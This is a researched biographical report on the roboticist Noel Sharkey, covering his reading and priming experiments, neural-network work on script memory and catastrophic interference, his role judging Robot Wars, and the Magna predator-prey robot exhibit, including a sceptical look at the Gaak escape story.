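# Noel Sharkey: his career in psychology, neural networks, robotics and robot ethics

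## Education, academic posts and early research on reading

Noel Sharkey (born Belfast, 1948) is emeritus professor of artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics at the University of Sheffield in England. According to *Noel Sharkey*, a profile by the German political foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, he has worked in AI, robotics and related fields for more than four decades and has concentrated on the ethics and law of their use since 2006. Journalists and public bodies seek his views partly because of that record and partly because British audiences know him as head judge of the television series *Robot Wars*. He also co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a non-governmental organisation that campaigns against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

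Sharkey left school at 15 and became a singer, according to *Noel Sharkey on robot intelligence* (2005), a post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks. Mind Hacks' *Lives Scientific* adds that he worked as an electrician, a gigging musician and a psychiatric nurse. He turned to psychology "to find out how my mind worked", he said in *Robot Wars*, an interview for the computing magazine cs4fn. After some years he decided that psychologists did not have the answers he wanted, and he looked in other departments. He told the magazine that after nearly forty years he knew no more about the mind than when he started, though he did know about "a lot of blind alleys".

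### Academic posts

The published biographies agree on the outline of his career but give few dates. ICRAC lists a doctorate in experimental psychology and a Doctorate of Science, and the University of Sheffield's *Emeritus Professor Noel Sharkey* puts PhD and DSc after his name. Neither gives the awarding university or the year. In the table below, the entries for 1984 and 1989 come from the addresses on two of his papers, so they show where he was working then, not when a post began or ended.

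| Date | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| Undated | Not named | Doctorate in experimental psychology |
| By 1984 | Yale University | Computer science; his first research post |
| 1984 | Stanford University | Department of Psychology |
| Undated | University of Essex | Language and linguistics; director of the Centre for Cognitive Science |
| 1989 | University of Exeter | Computer science; Centre for Connection Science |
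| From 1994 | University of Sheffield | Chair in computer science; later professor of AI and robotics and of public engagement; now emeritus |

*Global Media Forum* (2009), a report by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, places Sharkey's first research post at Yale. Two biographies, Robots and Avatars' *Professor Noel Sharkey* and Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Noel Sharkey*, also list Berkeley among his American universities. Their sentences about his career are almost identical, so they count as one source. ICRAC has nearly the same sentence but omits Berkeley. A short visit to Berkeley would explain why only some versions mention it.

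The biographies also disagree about his rank. JLA's *Professor Noel Sharkey*, a speakers' agency page, describes him as professor of computer science at Yale and professor of psychology at Stanford. ICRAC and the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung mention only research and teaching positions at the two universities. Their version is more likely, since he started his career at Yale and few people start as professors. JLA also says he directed the Centre for Connection Science at Sheffield, but his address in 1989 was a centre of that name at Exeter.

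### Scripts

Sharkey's early research was about reading, particularly how people understand what a text leaves out. Suppose that John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, and later pays and leaves. The story contains no waiter, bill or eating, yet any reader can say what John ate and what he paid for. In 1977, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, who worked on AI and psychology at Yale, argued that people can do this because they carry hundreds of scripts in memory. A script is a stored outline of a routine event, such as eating in a restaurant, that readers use to fill in the missing details.

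Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, adapted the restaurant script from Schank and Abelson. It has roles (customer, waiter, cook, cashier, owner) and props (tables, menu, food, bill, money, tip). The entry conditions are that the customer is hungry and has money. The results are that the customer is no longer hungry and has less money, while the owner has more. The script has four scenes (entering, ordering, eating and exiting), in which each action makes the next one possible. When a reader meets the word "restaurant", or a few lines that match the outline, the script becomes active and details from the text fill its open slots, with John as the customer, for example, and lasagna as the food. The script supplies everything else, so if John later has tomato stains on his shirt, the reader can guess that they came from the lasagna.

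The theory works only if people share roughly the same scripts, so Bower and colleagues tested whether they do. They asked 33 Stanford undergraduates to list what people generally do when they go to a restaurant. Only four of the 730 mentions were of actions that nobody else listed. Being seated, looking at the menu, ordering, eating, paying and leaving came up most often. But when the researchers asked for a "boring story" about an event instead of a list of actions, the answers varied a great deal. In later experiments, people who had read stories based on scripts tended to "remember" actions that the script implied but the story didn't mention, and to put scrambled actions back into their usual order.

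### Keeping track of several goals

Scripts cover routine events, but much of a story is not routine. A character may have several goals at once, and the reader has to work out which one an action serves. In *The Integration of Goals and Actions in Text Understanding*, Sharkey and Bower (1984) proposed that readers hold the relations between goals and actions in memory as an associative network, a set of linked nodes that pass activation to one another.

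In this network, a goal such as finding a girlfriend has links to general plans (consult a professional), and each plan has links to specific actions (use a dating service). Activation spreads down from the character's goals and out from the action the reader has just read about. Where the two paths meet, the reader checks whether the action is an instance of one that would serve the goal, and this check is faster when the node is more active. A character's activation, *A*, divides about equally among *K* active goals, so each goal gets about *A*/*K*. Checks should therefore be slower when a character has more active goals. Bower had found this pattern, the "goal-fan" effect, in a preliminary study in 1982.

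Participants in the new experiments read many very short stories on a screen. Each story gave up to four goals, such as John wanting to eat a hamburger, followed by an action, such as John going to McDonald's. Each goal appeared for three seconds, with a one-second pause before the next. Participants pressed one button if the action fulfilled any of the goals and another if it did not, and the researchers measured how long they took.

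The first experiment compared a single goal, three independent goals, and three goals that one action could satisfy. For example, someone who wants an outdoor life, work in a forest and greater physical strength can become a lumberjack. Each goal gets only a third of the activation *A*, but all three pass their share to the lumberjack node, which receives 3 × *A*/3 = *A*, as much as it would from one goal alone. Sharkey and Bower therefore expected responses to take no longer with three overlapping goals than with one. The results matched this prediction for both "yes" and "no" answers, and responses were faster with either a single goal or overlapping goals than with three independent goals (*p* < .001).

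In the second experiment, participants kept track of two or four goals, which were either independent or in conflicting pairs, such as wanting hamburgers and wanting Chinese food for the same dinner. Conflicting goals share general plans, in this case eating. If each goal divides activation *a* among *k* plans, a plan shared by *K* conflicting goals receives (*a*/*k*) × *K*, which for a pair is about twice what it would get from one goal. The activation divides again below the plans, because eating one dinner rules out the other. Sharkey and Bower reasoned that a highly active theme would make an unrelated action easy to dismiss, and participants did reject unrelated actions faster when the goals conflicted. They also responded slightly faster to actions that fulfilled a goal when the goals conflicted, but this difference was not significant. Responses took longer with four goals than with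 two in every case.

The four-page paper reports the direction of the differences and whether they were significant, but not the number of participants or the response times, so the size of the effects is unknown. Sharkey and Bower asked for more experiments. They saw that participants could have rejected the unrelated actions on theme alone, and they were already preparing false actions that fitted the theme, which should remove the advantage of conflicting goals.

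Another, simpler explanation could be that readers check goals one at a time, without spreading activation, and so slow down as the list grows. The "no" answers in the first experiment count against this, because readers would have to check all three goals before rejecting an action, yet three overlapping goals took no longer than one. But participants may have merged the three wishes into a single idea, life as a lumberjack, before the action appeared, which would have left them only one thing to check.

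### Recognising a word inside a story

The goal experiments explicitly asked participants to connect an action with a goal. Researchers have more difficulty establishing whether readers make such connections unprompted. In *Methodological Issues in Evaluating the Occurrence of Inferences*, Keenan and colleagues distinguished inferences that people draw while comprehending a text from those they draw only when questioned about it later. The false memories in the script experiments could have arisen at either point. To tell the two apart, researchers need a measure taken during reading that does not mention the inference.

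One such measure is the lexical decision task, which times how quickly a participant can decide whether a string of letters is a word. *Processing Facilitation in a Lexical Decision Task* describes the basic finding, known as priming, which David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt published in 1971. People recognise NURSE as a word sooner after DOCTOR than after BUTTER.

Sharkey and D. C. Mitchell used the task to look for evidence that readers use scripts. In *Word Recognition in a Functional Context* (1985), they had people read passages about familiar events at their own pace and then make lexical decisions. People responded faster to words that belonged to the event, such as MENU in a restaurant story. In *Lexical Processing and the Mechanism of Context Effects in Text Comprehension* (1989), Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey treated this as textual priming, in which the story as a whole, rather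 than the preceding word, speeds the decision. Amanda Sharkey, a frequent co-author, had also helped prepare the materials and analyse the data for the goal experiments.

Walter Kintsch and Ernest Mross reported a conflicting result in the same year. They showed similar texts at 150 milliseconds a word and found no clear advantage for words that fitted the event. In Kintsch's theory, a word first calls up all its associates regardless of context, and the context selects among them only about 300 or 400 milliseconds later. Kintsch and Mross suggested that Sharkey and Mitchell's participants had time for this later stage because they read at their own pace. Yet Kintsch and Mross found no clear effect with self-paced reading either, so pace cannot be the whole explanation. Sharkey and Sharkey thought the materials were a more likely cause. Sharkey and Mitchell had asked ordinary participants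 what belongs to each event, while Kintsch and Mross had used lists that a researcher drew up and participants then rated.

To test this, Sharkey and Sharkey wrote stories based on answers from Sharkey and Mitchell's participants and used a procedure close to Kintsch and Mross's. Twenty-four people each read 40 stories, half of them distractors, at 200 milliseconds a word. In a story about a child's birthday party, the string GAMES interrupted the text just after "balloon"; in the comparison sentence, FIRMS appeared just after "sofa". The word immediately before the string was never an associate of it, so according to Kintsch's theory nothing should have sped up the decision.

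Participants still accepted words that fitted the story faster than unrelated words. Early in a sentence, they took 810 milliseconds for fitting words and 903 for unrelated ones. The difference was 59 milliseconds at the ends of main clauses and 90 at the ends of subordinate clauses. The evidence was weakest for subordinate clauses, where the difference held across participants but narrowly missed the usual threshold across the test items (*p* < .067). Words shown without a story took only 724 milliseconds. Reading a story therefore slowed every decision, but the delay was smaller for words that fitted the script.

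Sharkey and Sharkey report that Keenan and colleagues suspected the party and restaurant results came from ordinary word-to-word priming, since a restaurant story contains many words, such as "waiter", that might prime MENU. Amanda Sharkey had tested this kind of priming in her doctoral research. She placed "boy" in a sentence and showed GIRL immediately afterwards, or two or four words later, and found no priming at any distance. When she scrambled the same sentences into lists of words, "boy" did prime GIRL, but only when GIRL came directly after it. Her findings make word-to-word priming an unlikely explanation of the results, though this conclusion rests on a failure to find an effect in one set of sentences.

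### What response times can show about memory

A difference in response time is good evidence that context affected a decision, but weaker evidence about which part of the decision changed. Someone who has just read about a restaurant may be readier to answer "yes" to MENU without having identified the letters any sooner. *Processing Facilitation in a Lexical Decision Task* found that such response bias contributes to priming, and warned that studies which ignore accuracy may mislead. Sharkey and Sharkey reported error rates that were all below one per cent, so their participants were not gaining speed by guessing carelessly, but with so few errors it is hard to measure bias.

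Many psychologists held that word recognition is modular, meaning that it finishes before general knowledge can affect it. An advantage for MENU does not rule this out, because the button press comes after recognition and knowledge could have had its effect in between. Sharkey and Sharkey conceded that no technique of the time could settle the matter. They claimed that no modular theory yet had enough computational detail to predict their results, and that their own theory did.

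Response times can show how long a script's influence lasts, but they are least informative about the form in which memory holds it. A later study, *The effects of multiple script priming on word recognition*, used four-sentence scripts followed by lexical decisions on words to the left or right of centre, so that each word reached one half of the brain first. A related script helped the right hemisphere even when unrelated text followed it, whereas the left hemisphere lost the benefit. In *Making the Connection*, McKoon, Ratcliff and Seifert tested memory more directly. They had people read a long list of stories and then judge whether phrases were old or new, placing one phrase just before another to see whether two stories about the same kind of event had become connected.

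None of these methods requires memory to store the restaurant script as a single record with a title and four scenes. MENU would have the same advantage if memory held many separate facts about restaurants, linked closely enough to become active together. By 1989 Sharkey had adopted an explanation of this kind. In the neural network model that he and Amanda Sharkey tested against Kintsch's, general knowledge consists of many interconnected propositions. A restaurant story makes the relevant ones settle into a stable pattern, which keeps the meanings of words such as MENU readily accessible.

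## Research on neural networks

Sharkey worked in connectionism, the study of mind and computation through networks of simple connected units, now usually called neural networks. His explanation of why the word MENU comes readily to someone reading about a restaurant belongs to this field. By 1986 he was publishing on neural networks, at first as a way to store scripts, and by the 1990s he was also studying why the networks forget.

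### How a neural network learns

Each unit in a neural network takes in numbers from outside the network or from other units, multiplies each by the weight of the connection it arrived on, and adds up the results. A linear unit passes on this sum unchanged. A threshold unit is on (1) if the sum is above a set value and off (0) otherwise, while a continuous unit can be partly active. The network's knowledge is in its weights. McClelland (1994), in *The Organization of Memory*, describes storage as changing these weights in response to input, which allows a network to build up knowledge in small steps.

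In training by error correction, the network receives an input, produces an output, and changes its weights to bring that output closer to the right answer. For a linear unit the rule is

Δ*w* = *η*(*t* − *y*)*x*

where *x* is the input on a connection, *y* is the unit's output, *t* is the target and *η* is a small number that sets the pace of learning. If the input on a connection was 0, its weight stays the same, because it contributed nothing to the error. Many networks also have hidden units between input and output. Backpropagation extends the rule to these by working backwards from the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error.

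A network trained in this way normally has to be shown the whole set of patterns many times. *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks* (French, 1997) explains that each pass adjusts the weights slightly, until they suit all the patterns at once. People mostly learn things one after another, and this difference later became the subject of Sharkey's best-known work on networks.

### BACAS, a network that stores scripts

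In the script theory of the 1970s, a reader finds a script, such as the one for restaurants, and fills in its slots. In *Mixing Binary and Continuous Connection Schemes for Knowledge Access*, Sharkey, Sutcliffe and Wobcke (1986) described a network that could find the script. They designed BACAS (Binary and Continuous Activation System) to supply knowledge of the world to programs that understand ordinary language. It was a content-addressable memory, meaning that part of a stored item is enough to retrieve the rest.

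BACAS had two layers. The lower "micro-layer" had 184 continuous units, which represented things like the individual actions in a story. The upper "macro-layer" had 46 threshold units, and patterns across these represented ten knowledge structures similar to scripts.

Retrieval in a network of this kind depends on a quantity called energy. In its standard form, which goes back to the physicist John Hopfield's work of 1982, the energy of a set of threshold units is

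*E* = −½ Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *θ*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

where *s* is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight between two units, and *θ* is a unit's threshold. Energy is low when units with positive connections are on together. If the connections are symmetrical and units update one at a time, no update can raise the energy, so the network runs downhill until it reaches a state where no unit has reason to change. A designer who chooses the weights well can make these resting states the stored scripts.

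A made-up network of six threshold units, far smaller than BACAS, shows how part of a script brings back the whole. Three units stand for being seated, ordering and paying the bill in a restaurant, and three for waiting, boarding and paying the fare on a bus trip. Units in the same script have connections of +1, units in different scripts have connections of −1, and every threshold is 0.5. Suppose a text mentions ordering, so that unit is held on and the energy is 0.5. The "seated" unit now receives 1, which is above its threshold, so it switches on and the energy falls to 0. The "bill" unit then receives 2 and switches on too, lowering the energy to −1.5. The bus units receive only negative input and stay off.

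If the character then leaves the restaurant and boards a bus, the text holds the "boarding" unit on. Each restaurant unit still receives 2 from its partners and −1 from "boarding", so it stays above its threshold. The other two bus units each receive 1 − 3 = −2 and stay off. The network is stuck at an energy of 2, although the full bus script has an energy of −1.5. Switching off any one restaurant unit would raise the energy to 2.5, and the network cannot make a change that raises its energy.

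A Boltzmann machine, a type of network that Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski developed in the early 1980s, escapes such traps because its units sometimes make random changes that raise the energy. A change that raises it by Δ*E* has a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^(Δ*E*/*T*)), where *T* is a "temperature" that the machine lowers as it settles. In the bus example, a restaurant unit would switch off about 38 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, but less than 1 per cent of the time at 0.1. The method can be slow because the machine has to pass through many states before it settles.

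Sharkey and his co-authors replaced this random search with a "pulse-out", which produces the leap in energy directly. It also had the advantage of leaving BACAS a short Hamming distance from an appropriate pattern. Hamming distance is the number of units in which two patterns differ. In the six-unit example, the stuck state is five units from the bus script. Turning off the three restaurant units would leave it only two away, and both remaining steps would lower the energy. In a simulation, BACAS moved from one pattern to the next in response to external input, as a reader must when a story changes scene.

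BACAS shares the limits of this kind of network. Hopfield found that a network of *N* threshold units can store about 0.15*N* random patterns before recall errors become severe. For the 46 units in BACAS, that is about seven patterns, and it stored ten. Scripts are not random patterns, so ten was not necessarily too many, but storing the hundreds of scripts that Schank and Abelson had in mind would require a much larger network. Networks of this type can also settle into blends of stored patterns that match no real event.

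A script's roles, such as customer and waiter, are even harder to represent. If one unit is on for "ordering" and another is on for "paying", they do not record that the same person did both. To do what Schank and Abelson's scripts did, a network like BACAS would also need a way to link people to actions.

### Catastrophic interference

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published a finding that called into question the use of trained networks as models of human memory. They taught a backpropagation network the 17 sums that add one to a number from 1 to 9, in either order, until it got them all right. Then they taught it the 17 sums that add two. Correct answers on the first set fell from 100 per cent to 20 within five rounds of the new training, to 1 per cent after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. At first the network even got worse at 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets. This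 sudden loss of what a network has learned when it is trained on something new is called catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting.

People forget too, but gradually. In a 1959 experiment, participants learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then the same syllables with different adjectives. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task. After the same amount of new training, people still remembered about half of the old pairs, while the network produced almost none. McCloskey and Cohen tried adding hidden units, changing the learning rate, giving extra practice on the first list and freezing some of the weights, but none of these solved the problem.

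Roger Ratcliff confirmed the effect in 1990 with recognition tests, in which a network must distinguish items it has studied from new ones. A single round of training on new material could seriously impair its memory of earlier material. Ratcliff also found that his networks became worse at this task as they learned more, whereas people become better.

Others thought the problem was exaggerated. Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated McCloskey and Cohen's simulations with slight changes to the training procedure, got very different results, and concluded that the problem was less general than McCloskey and Cohen had suggested. They also found that a network could often relearn what it seemed to have lost with very little retraining, so some of the old knowledge must have survived in the weights.

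The following example, devised for this report, shows the mechanism in a single linear unit with two inputs and starting weights of (0, 0). The unit is first trained to output 1 for the input (1, 1), and error correction raises both weights equally, to (0.5, 0.5). It is then trained to output 0 for the input (1, 0). Only the first weight has a non-zero input, so only that weight changes, and the weights become (0, 0.5). The unit's output for (1, 1), which was correct before, is now 0.5, although weights of (0, 1) would give the correct output for both inputs. The table shows further training, which alternates between the two inputs and corrects the error completely each time.

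| Lesson | Weights afterwards | Answer to (1, 1); target 1 | Answer to (1, 0); target 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) → 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) → 0 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 1) → 1 | (0.25, 0.75) | 1 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) → 0 | (0, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0 |
| (1, 1) → 1 | (0.125, 0.875) | 1 | 0.125 |
| (1, 0) → 0 | (0, 0.875) | 0.875 | 0 |

Each round halves the damage, and the weights approach (0, 1). With those weights, the unit copies its second input, which is the rule behind both lessons. Any further lesson that follows this rule produces no error, so the weights don't change and the earlier learning is preserved.

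### Catastrophic remembering and HARM

In 1993, Noel Sharkey gave a conference paper in New Zealand, *Interference and discrimination in trained networks by the backpropagation algorithm*. He and Amanda Sharkey published a fuller treatment in 1995, *An Analysis of Catastrophic Interference*, in which they used formal analysis and simulations to work out when and why interference happens.

They found that interference can disappear entirely if the training data come from a function the network can learn, rather than from arbitrary pairings such as nonsense syllables and adjectives. The network must also come close to an "ideal" geometry, which in the two-input example means weights near (0, 1). This requires either a representative training set at the start or enough training sets in sequence.

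This helps explain why McCloskey and Cohen found disastrous interference where others found a manageable problem. Addition is a learnable function, but the sums that add one are a poor sample of it. A network could get all 17 right by always answering one more than the larger number, but that rule fails on 2 + 5. Phil Hetherington reached a similar result by a different method. According to Robert French's workshop summary, *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, Hetherington first trained networks on many items of the same type as those they would later learn in sequence. This virtually eliminated interference, as measured by the time needed to relearn the old items.

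The Sharkeys' more original finding was that this solution can leave a network unable to distinguish what it has learned from what it has not, a problem they called catastrophic remembering. A common way to test a network's recognition memory is to train it to reproduce each input as its output. An item counts as familiar if the network reproduces it accurately, and as new if the network makes a large error. But a network that learns enough items may learn to copy any input. For example, a linear network with two inputs and two outputs that has learned to reproduce (1, 0) and (0, 1) will also reproduce (1, 1) perfectly, although it was not trained on that input. The network has generalised correctly, but every possible input now counts as familiar.

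The Sharkeys found that making a network respond only to small regions around the items it has learned restores discrimination. However, new training easily disrupts these "localized" geometries, and catastrophic interference returns. A backpropagation network is therefore prone to either poor discrimination or catastrophic interference, depending on how it divides the space of possible inputs.

The Sharkeys proposed the Hebbian Autoassociative Recognition Memory (HARM), which was formally guaranteed to avoid both failures. "Hebbian" refers to the psychologist Donald Hebb's principle that connections grow stronger between units that are active together, and "autoassociative" means that the memory links each pattern to itself. They described HARM as essentially a neural network version of a simple look-up table. Each item in a table has its own entry, so adding an item does not change the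 others, and an item without an entry can be identified as new.

HARM needs a lot of memory, as its inventors acknowledged. They proposed it as a benchmark, and reported that it needed no more resources than the other solutions they compared with it. This reflects badly on the rival methods, because a network that uses as much memory as a look-up table ought to do something the table can't, and the usual candidate is generalisation. French points out that look-up tables are completely stable but cannot generalise to new inputs or cope with damaged ones. To the extent that HARM behaves like a table, it lacks the abilities that first attracted psychologists to networks.

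### Later work on forgetting

French referred readers to the Sharkeys' paper for the underlying causes of interference. His own solution was to mix old material with new, as in the table above, but without keeping the old material. He asked how he could still vividly remember his grandfather's kitchen table, which he had not seen for twenty years, after seeing thousands of other tables. He proposed that long-term memory generates approximations of what it holds and rehearses those.

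French's network has one area for new learning and another for final storage. When a new pattern arrives, the system feeds random inputs through the storage area and records the outputs. These input-output pairs, which Anthony Robins had introduced in 1995 as "pseudopatterns", reflect what the stored weights do, though none is a real memory. The learning area trains on the new pattern and the pseudopatterns together until it has learned them all, and its weights then replace those in storage. In French's experiments, the network forgot gradually, while a standard network forgot catastrophically.

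Rehearsal does not solve the other problem the Sharkeys described, catastrophic remembering, in which a network trained to reproduce its inputs learns to copy any input. Pseudopatterns from such a network will train the next version to do the same. At the end of the 1990s, researchers still had no ready solution to this problem for memory networks of this type.

Researchers are still comparing shared and separate storage. *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) compared three artificial memories as they took in 40 items one after another. When all the items shared the same parameters, retention of the first item fell from 0.82 to 0.48. A second version added a penalty for moving away from earlier settings, similar to elastic weight consolidation, a popular method from 2017, but did no better. The third gave each item its own parameters and then froze them, and retention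 of the first item stayed at about 0.82.

The design should produce the flat line, since storing a new item cannot alter parameters that the item does not use. The remedy is similar to HARM's and probably has a similar drawback, because separate parameters for each item take up more space as items accumulate. The 1995 standard still applies to it.

### The journal *Connection Science*

Much of this debate took place in *Connection science*, a quarterly journal that Carfax began publishing in 1989 with Sharkey as founding editor. Its subtitle listed neural computing, artificial intelligence and cognitive research as its subjects. The journal published the Sharkeys' analysis and Robins's paper on pseudopatterns in 1995, and French's paper on his two-part network in 1997. It gave psychologists and computer scientists working on the problem a common place to publish. In 2002 it widened its scope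 to adaptive robotics and other computing inspired by biology, according to the description *connection science* on the website Chatbots.org.

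## Television, museums and honours

Sharkey was head judge on the British television show *Robot Wars* throughout both its runs, from 1998 to 2004 and from 2016 to 2018. At its peak, the show had about six million viewers in Britain.

### Judging *Robot Wars*

Teams, most of them amateurs, built radio-controlled machines and drove them against each other in an arena. Many were family groups who gave up much of their spare time, according to Aberystwyth University's *A lecturer in Robot Wars* (2001), which describes the experience of Myra Wilson, a computer scientist there and one of Sharkey's fellow judges. A bout lasted five minutes. A robot lost if it stopped moving, fell into a pit in the floor or left the arena. It also had to avoid the producers' heavier "house robots", such as Sir Killalot. If both machines were still working at the end, three judges chose the winner.

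In the original series, the judges scored each robot on damage to its opponent, aggression, control and style, weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Aggression was how far a robot attacked instead of staying out of trouble, control covered the driving, and style covered tricks such as a robot turning itself the right way up. The 2016 revival dropped style and gave 3 to aggression, 2 to damage and 1 to control. A robot ahead only on damage could therefore beat one ahead only on aggression under the old weights but lose to it under the new ones.

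In Vice's 2016 *An Interview With Professor Noel Sharkey, The Godfather of Robot Wars*, Sharkey said that each judge voted alone and then compared decisions with the others. They generally agreed, and he remembered two or three split votes at most in the new series. Voting alone stops judges from swaying each other, but it doesn't help when all three rely on the same wrong information. Sharkey told cs4fn that in one very close match, someone told the judges that an object in the arena was the motor from one robot. It was a wheel from the other, and they found out too late to change the decision. The judges depended on such reports because they were short of time, although they could spend up to 45 minutes on a decision while an audience of 2,000 waited. Sharkey felt they had made at least one terrible mistake in every series up to then.

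He also disagreed with the rule that a robot counted as immobilised, and lost, if even one of its motors stopped for 30 seconds. Sharkey thought that "immobilised" should mean unable to move, but he could not persuade the producers. Then, in a children's contest for the American channel Nickelodeon, one robot's wheels stopped turning and the house robots went in to finish it off. The robot used its two front lifting spikes like crutches to hobble around the arena. Sharkey says that it evaded the house robots for twenty minutes and that one of them ended up in the pit. The producers changed the rule. This account is Sharkey's alone, and twenty minutes is a long time in a contest of five-minute bouts.

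The machines became much more powerful. In the first series the judges could sit with their feet in the arena, but by the third they were hiding under their table from flying nuts and bolts. Sharkey calculated that the spinning bar on Carbide, a robot in the revival, had more than ten times the energy of Hypno-Disc, a favourite from the original series. He attributed the increase to better motors and to lithium polymer batteries, which are lighter than the old lead-acid ones and deliver power faster. A spinning weapon's energy rises with the square of its speed, so the same bar carries ten times the energy when it turns about 3.2 times as fast.

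Sharkey had been reluctant to take part. In *The legacy of TV's Robot Wars*, which he wrote for the BBC when the programme returned in 2016, he said he had feared for his reputation as a professor and had thought of leaving after the first series. He stayed because the young people at his talks began asking much better questions, about types of motor, gearing and torque. These questions suggest that they learned something from watching, but are weak evidence that the programme created an interest in engineering, since children who come to hear a *Robot Wars* judge are likely to be keen already.

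His fear had some basis. The Register's *AI prof* (2008) introduced him as a "media prof" best known from *Robot Wars* and ridiculed his warning that terrorists might use robots.

### Two objections to the programme

Some critics said the machines were not real robots because people drove them by radio. Sharkey replied in 2016 that the word has always had a wider meaning. It comes from a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that opened in 1921, and South Africans use it for traffic lights. The inventor Nikola Tesla demonstrated radio-controlled boats in 1898 and, according to Sharkey, called them robots once the word existed.

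This is a fair answer about the word, though Čapek is an awkward example to cite, since the robots in his play act for themselves and eventually rebel. It does not address the technical point that a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements poses problems that a remote-controlled one does not. Sharkey relied on this distinction himself when he told Vice that he worked with autonomous robots and that the technology in the programme was "not quite at that level".

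Teachers in particular had suggested to him that *Robot Wars* glorified violence. Sharkey himself brought up the police in Dallas, who that month had used a remote-controlled robot to carry explosives into a building and kill a man suspected of shooting 12 officers. He found this disquieting, but thought it had no more to do with the programme than chess has to do with warfare. He described *Robot Wars* as a sport between engineers and gave examples of their generosity. At one world championship, an Australian team arrived with its robot in pieces after an airport search, and a rival team, Diotoir, lent them the better of its two robots.

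The comparison with chess is too generous, because chess players do not win by smashing their opponent's pieces in front of a cheering crowd. Sharkey's point that the contestants attacked machines and treated each other well is stronger. But the teachers were presumably concerned about the effect on children who watched, and neither side offered evidence on that. The programme's image does seem to have discouraged women from entering. Sharkey told cs4fn that few women's teams entered because people saw the programme as full of "testosterone-fueled aggression", a view he thought mistaken. He later launched a prize for the best female role model in *Robot Wars*, according to the IET's *Professor Noel Sharkey launches Best Robot Wars Female Role Model award*.

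### Other programmes and competitions

In *Techno Games*, a non-violent spin-off from *Robot Wars*, robots competed in Olympic-style events such as sprinting, swimming, rope climbing and the javelin. Many schools entered. Sharkey was its technical expert, or "techspert", for four series. He also co-presented *Bright Sparks*, a science and engineering challenge for BBC Northern Ireland. A children's programme with a robot presenter reached development, but the BBC turned it down. Sharkey had argued that a robot could easily remember a script and follow a set route across the studio floor, and that the hard part would be giving it a personality.

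Outside television, he ran contests in which children and young adults built and controlled robots. According to ICRAC, the participants came from 26 countries, and the contests included a national creative robotics competition in China and a schools' competition in Egypt.

### The robots at Magna

Sharkey's largest public experiment was at the Magna science centre in Rotherham, near Sheffield, where he headed a creative robotics unit. He told cs4fn that he liked working in a museum because he could do research without having to find an industrial use for it, and visitors could watch science as it happened, "warts and all". The Independent's *It's life, Jim, but not as we know it* reported the launch of the £500,000 project, which had taken 18 months to prepare. Five large predator robots with metal fangs shared an arena with six smaller prey robots, and from 27 March 2002 the public could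 watch them in half-hour shows in a 500-seat auditorium.

The robots moved on their own, and energy served as their food. The prey recharged their solar panels under bright white lights, while the predators caught them and drained their batteries. Infra-red sensors let each robot tell friend from foe. A set of computerised "genes" determined when, where and how fast the robot moved.

The researchers planned to let these genes evolve over two years. From time to time they would pick the two robots with the most energy, copy half the genes of each into another robot, and replace the weakest with it. If ten numbers controlled a predator's movements, for example, the new predator might take five from each parent. Genes that helped a robot feed should therefore spread, and those of the weakest should disappear. Sharkey expected the predators to fight each other over the prey at first, but he hoped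 they would eventually hunt in packs.

Five predators are a very small group for this method, which more often uses dozens or hundreds of candidates. Replacing one can remove up to a fifth of the group's variety, and recombining the remaining genes cannot create new ones. New genes come from mutation, or random changes to existing genes. The Independent's account of the plan does not include mutation.

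Energy is also an unreliable measure of progress when predators and prey are both evolving. If both improve, the predators may catch no more than before, and if the prey get worse, unchanged predators will look fitter. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing later predators against copies of earlier prey.

The project became famous for the escape of a small robot called Gaak on 19 June 2002. Higgens reported in *Robot learns how to escape from exhibition* (2002) that Sharkey had taken Gaak out of the arena and left it in a makeshift paddock. When he came back 15 minutes later, it had forced its way out. It had gone down an access slope and through the front door to the entrance of the car park, where a visitor, Dan Lowthorpe, nearly drove over it. Sharkey said that the robots were "becoming more intelligent by the day" and that Gaak's ability to find its way out had surprised everyone.

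Several outlets carried the story with very little independent evidence. Lemonodor's *'Thinking' Robot In Escape Bid* (2002), a sceptical blog post, quotes a version from the Australian newspaper *The Age* that matches Higgens's almost word for word. Neowin's *Robot makes a dash for its life* summarises a BBC report with the same details and a similar quotation from a motorist. All these reports rely on Sharkey and Lowthorpe. Lowthorpe's account supports the claim that the robot reached the car park, but nobody in these reports describes seeing it leave the paddock or cross the building.

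Gaak probably did get out, but there is no good reason to think it had learned how to escape. A robot that keeps moving and pushes against a flimsy barrier may break through by chance, and a slope would then carry it towards the door. If Gaak was one of the prey, which needed bright light to feed, daylight from the doorway could also have attracted it. Evolution in the arena rewarded robots for gathering energy, and leaving the building would not have helped them do that. To show that Gaak had learned a route, Sharkey would have had to put it back in the paddock several times and compare it with a robot that had not been through the experiment.

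### The Senior Media Fellowship

From 2004 Sharkey held a Senior Media Fellowship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder of research. These fellowships paid for academics to spend time away from their normal duties explaining their subjects to the public. University of York's *Engineering gets new public advocate* (2005) reports that another holder, the electronics professor David Howard, received £120,000 over three years to spend 30 per cent of his time on this work. The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy also had a three-year fellowship, to promote mathematics on radio and television and in print, according to the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2005). The Lifeboat Foundation says Sharkey used his fellowship to engage people in debates about science and engineering, often in combination with the arts. The foundation mentions exhibitions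 at Magna and at the Think Tank museum in Birmingham, and mechanical art for the regeneration of the Ancoats district of Manchester.

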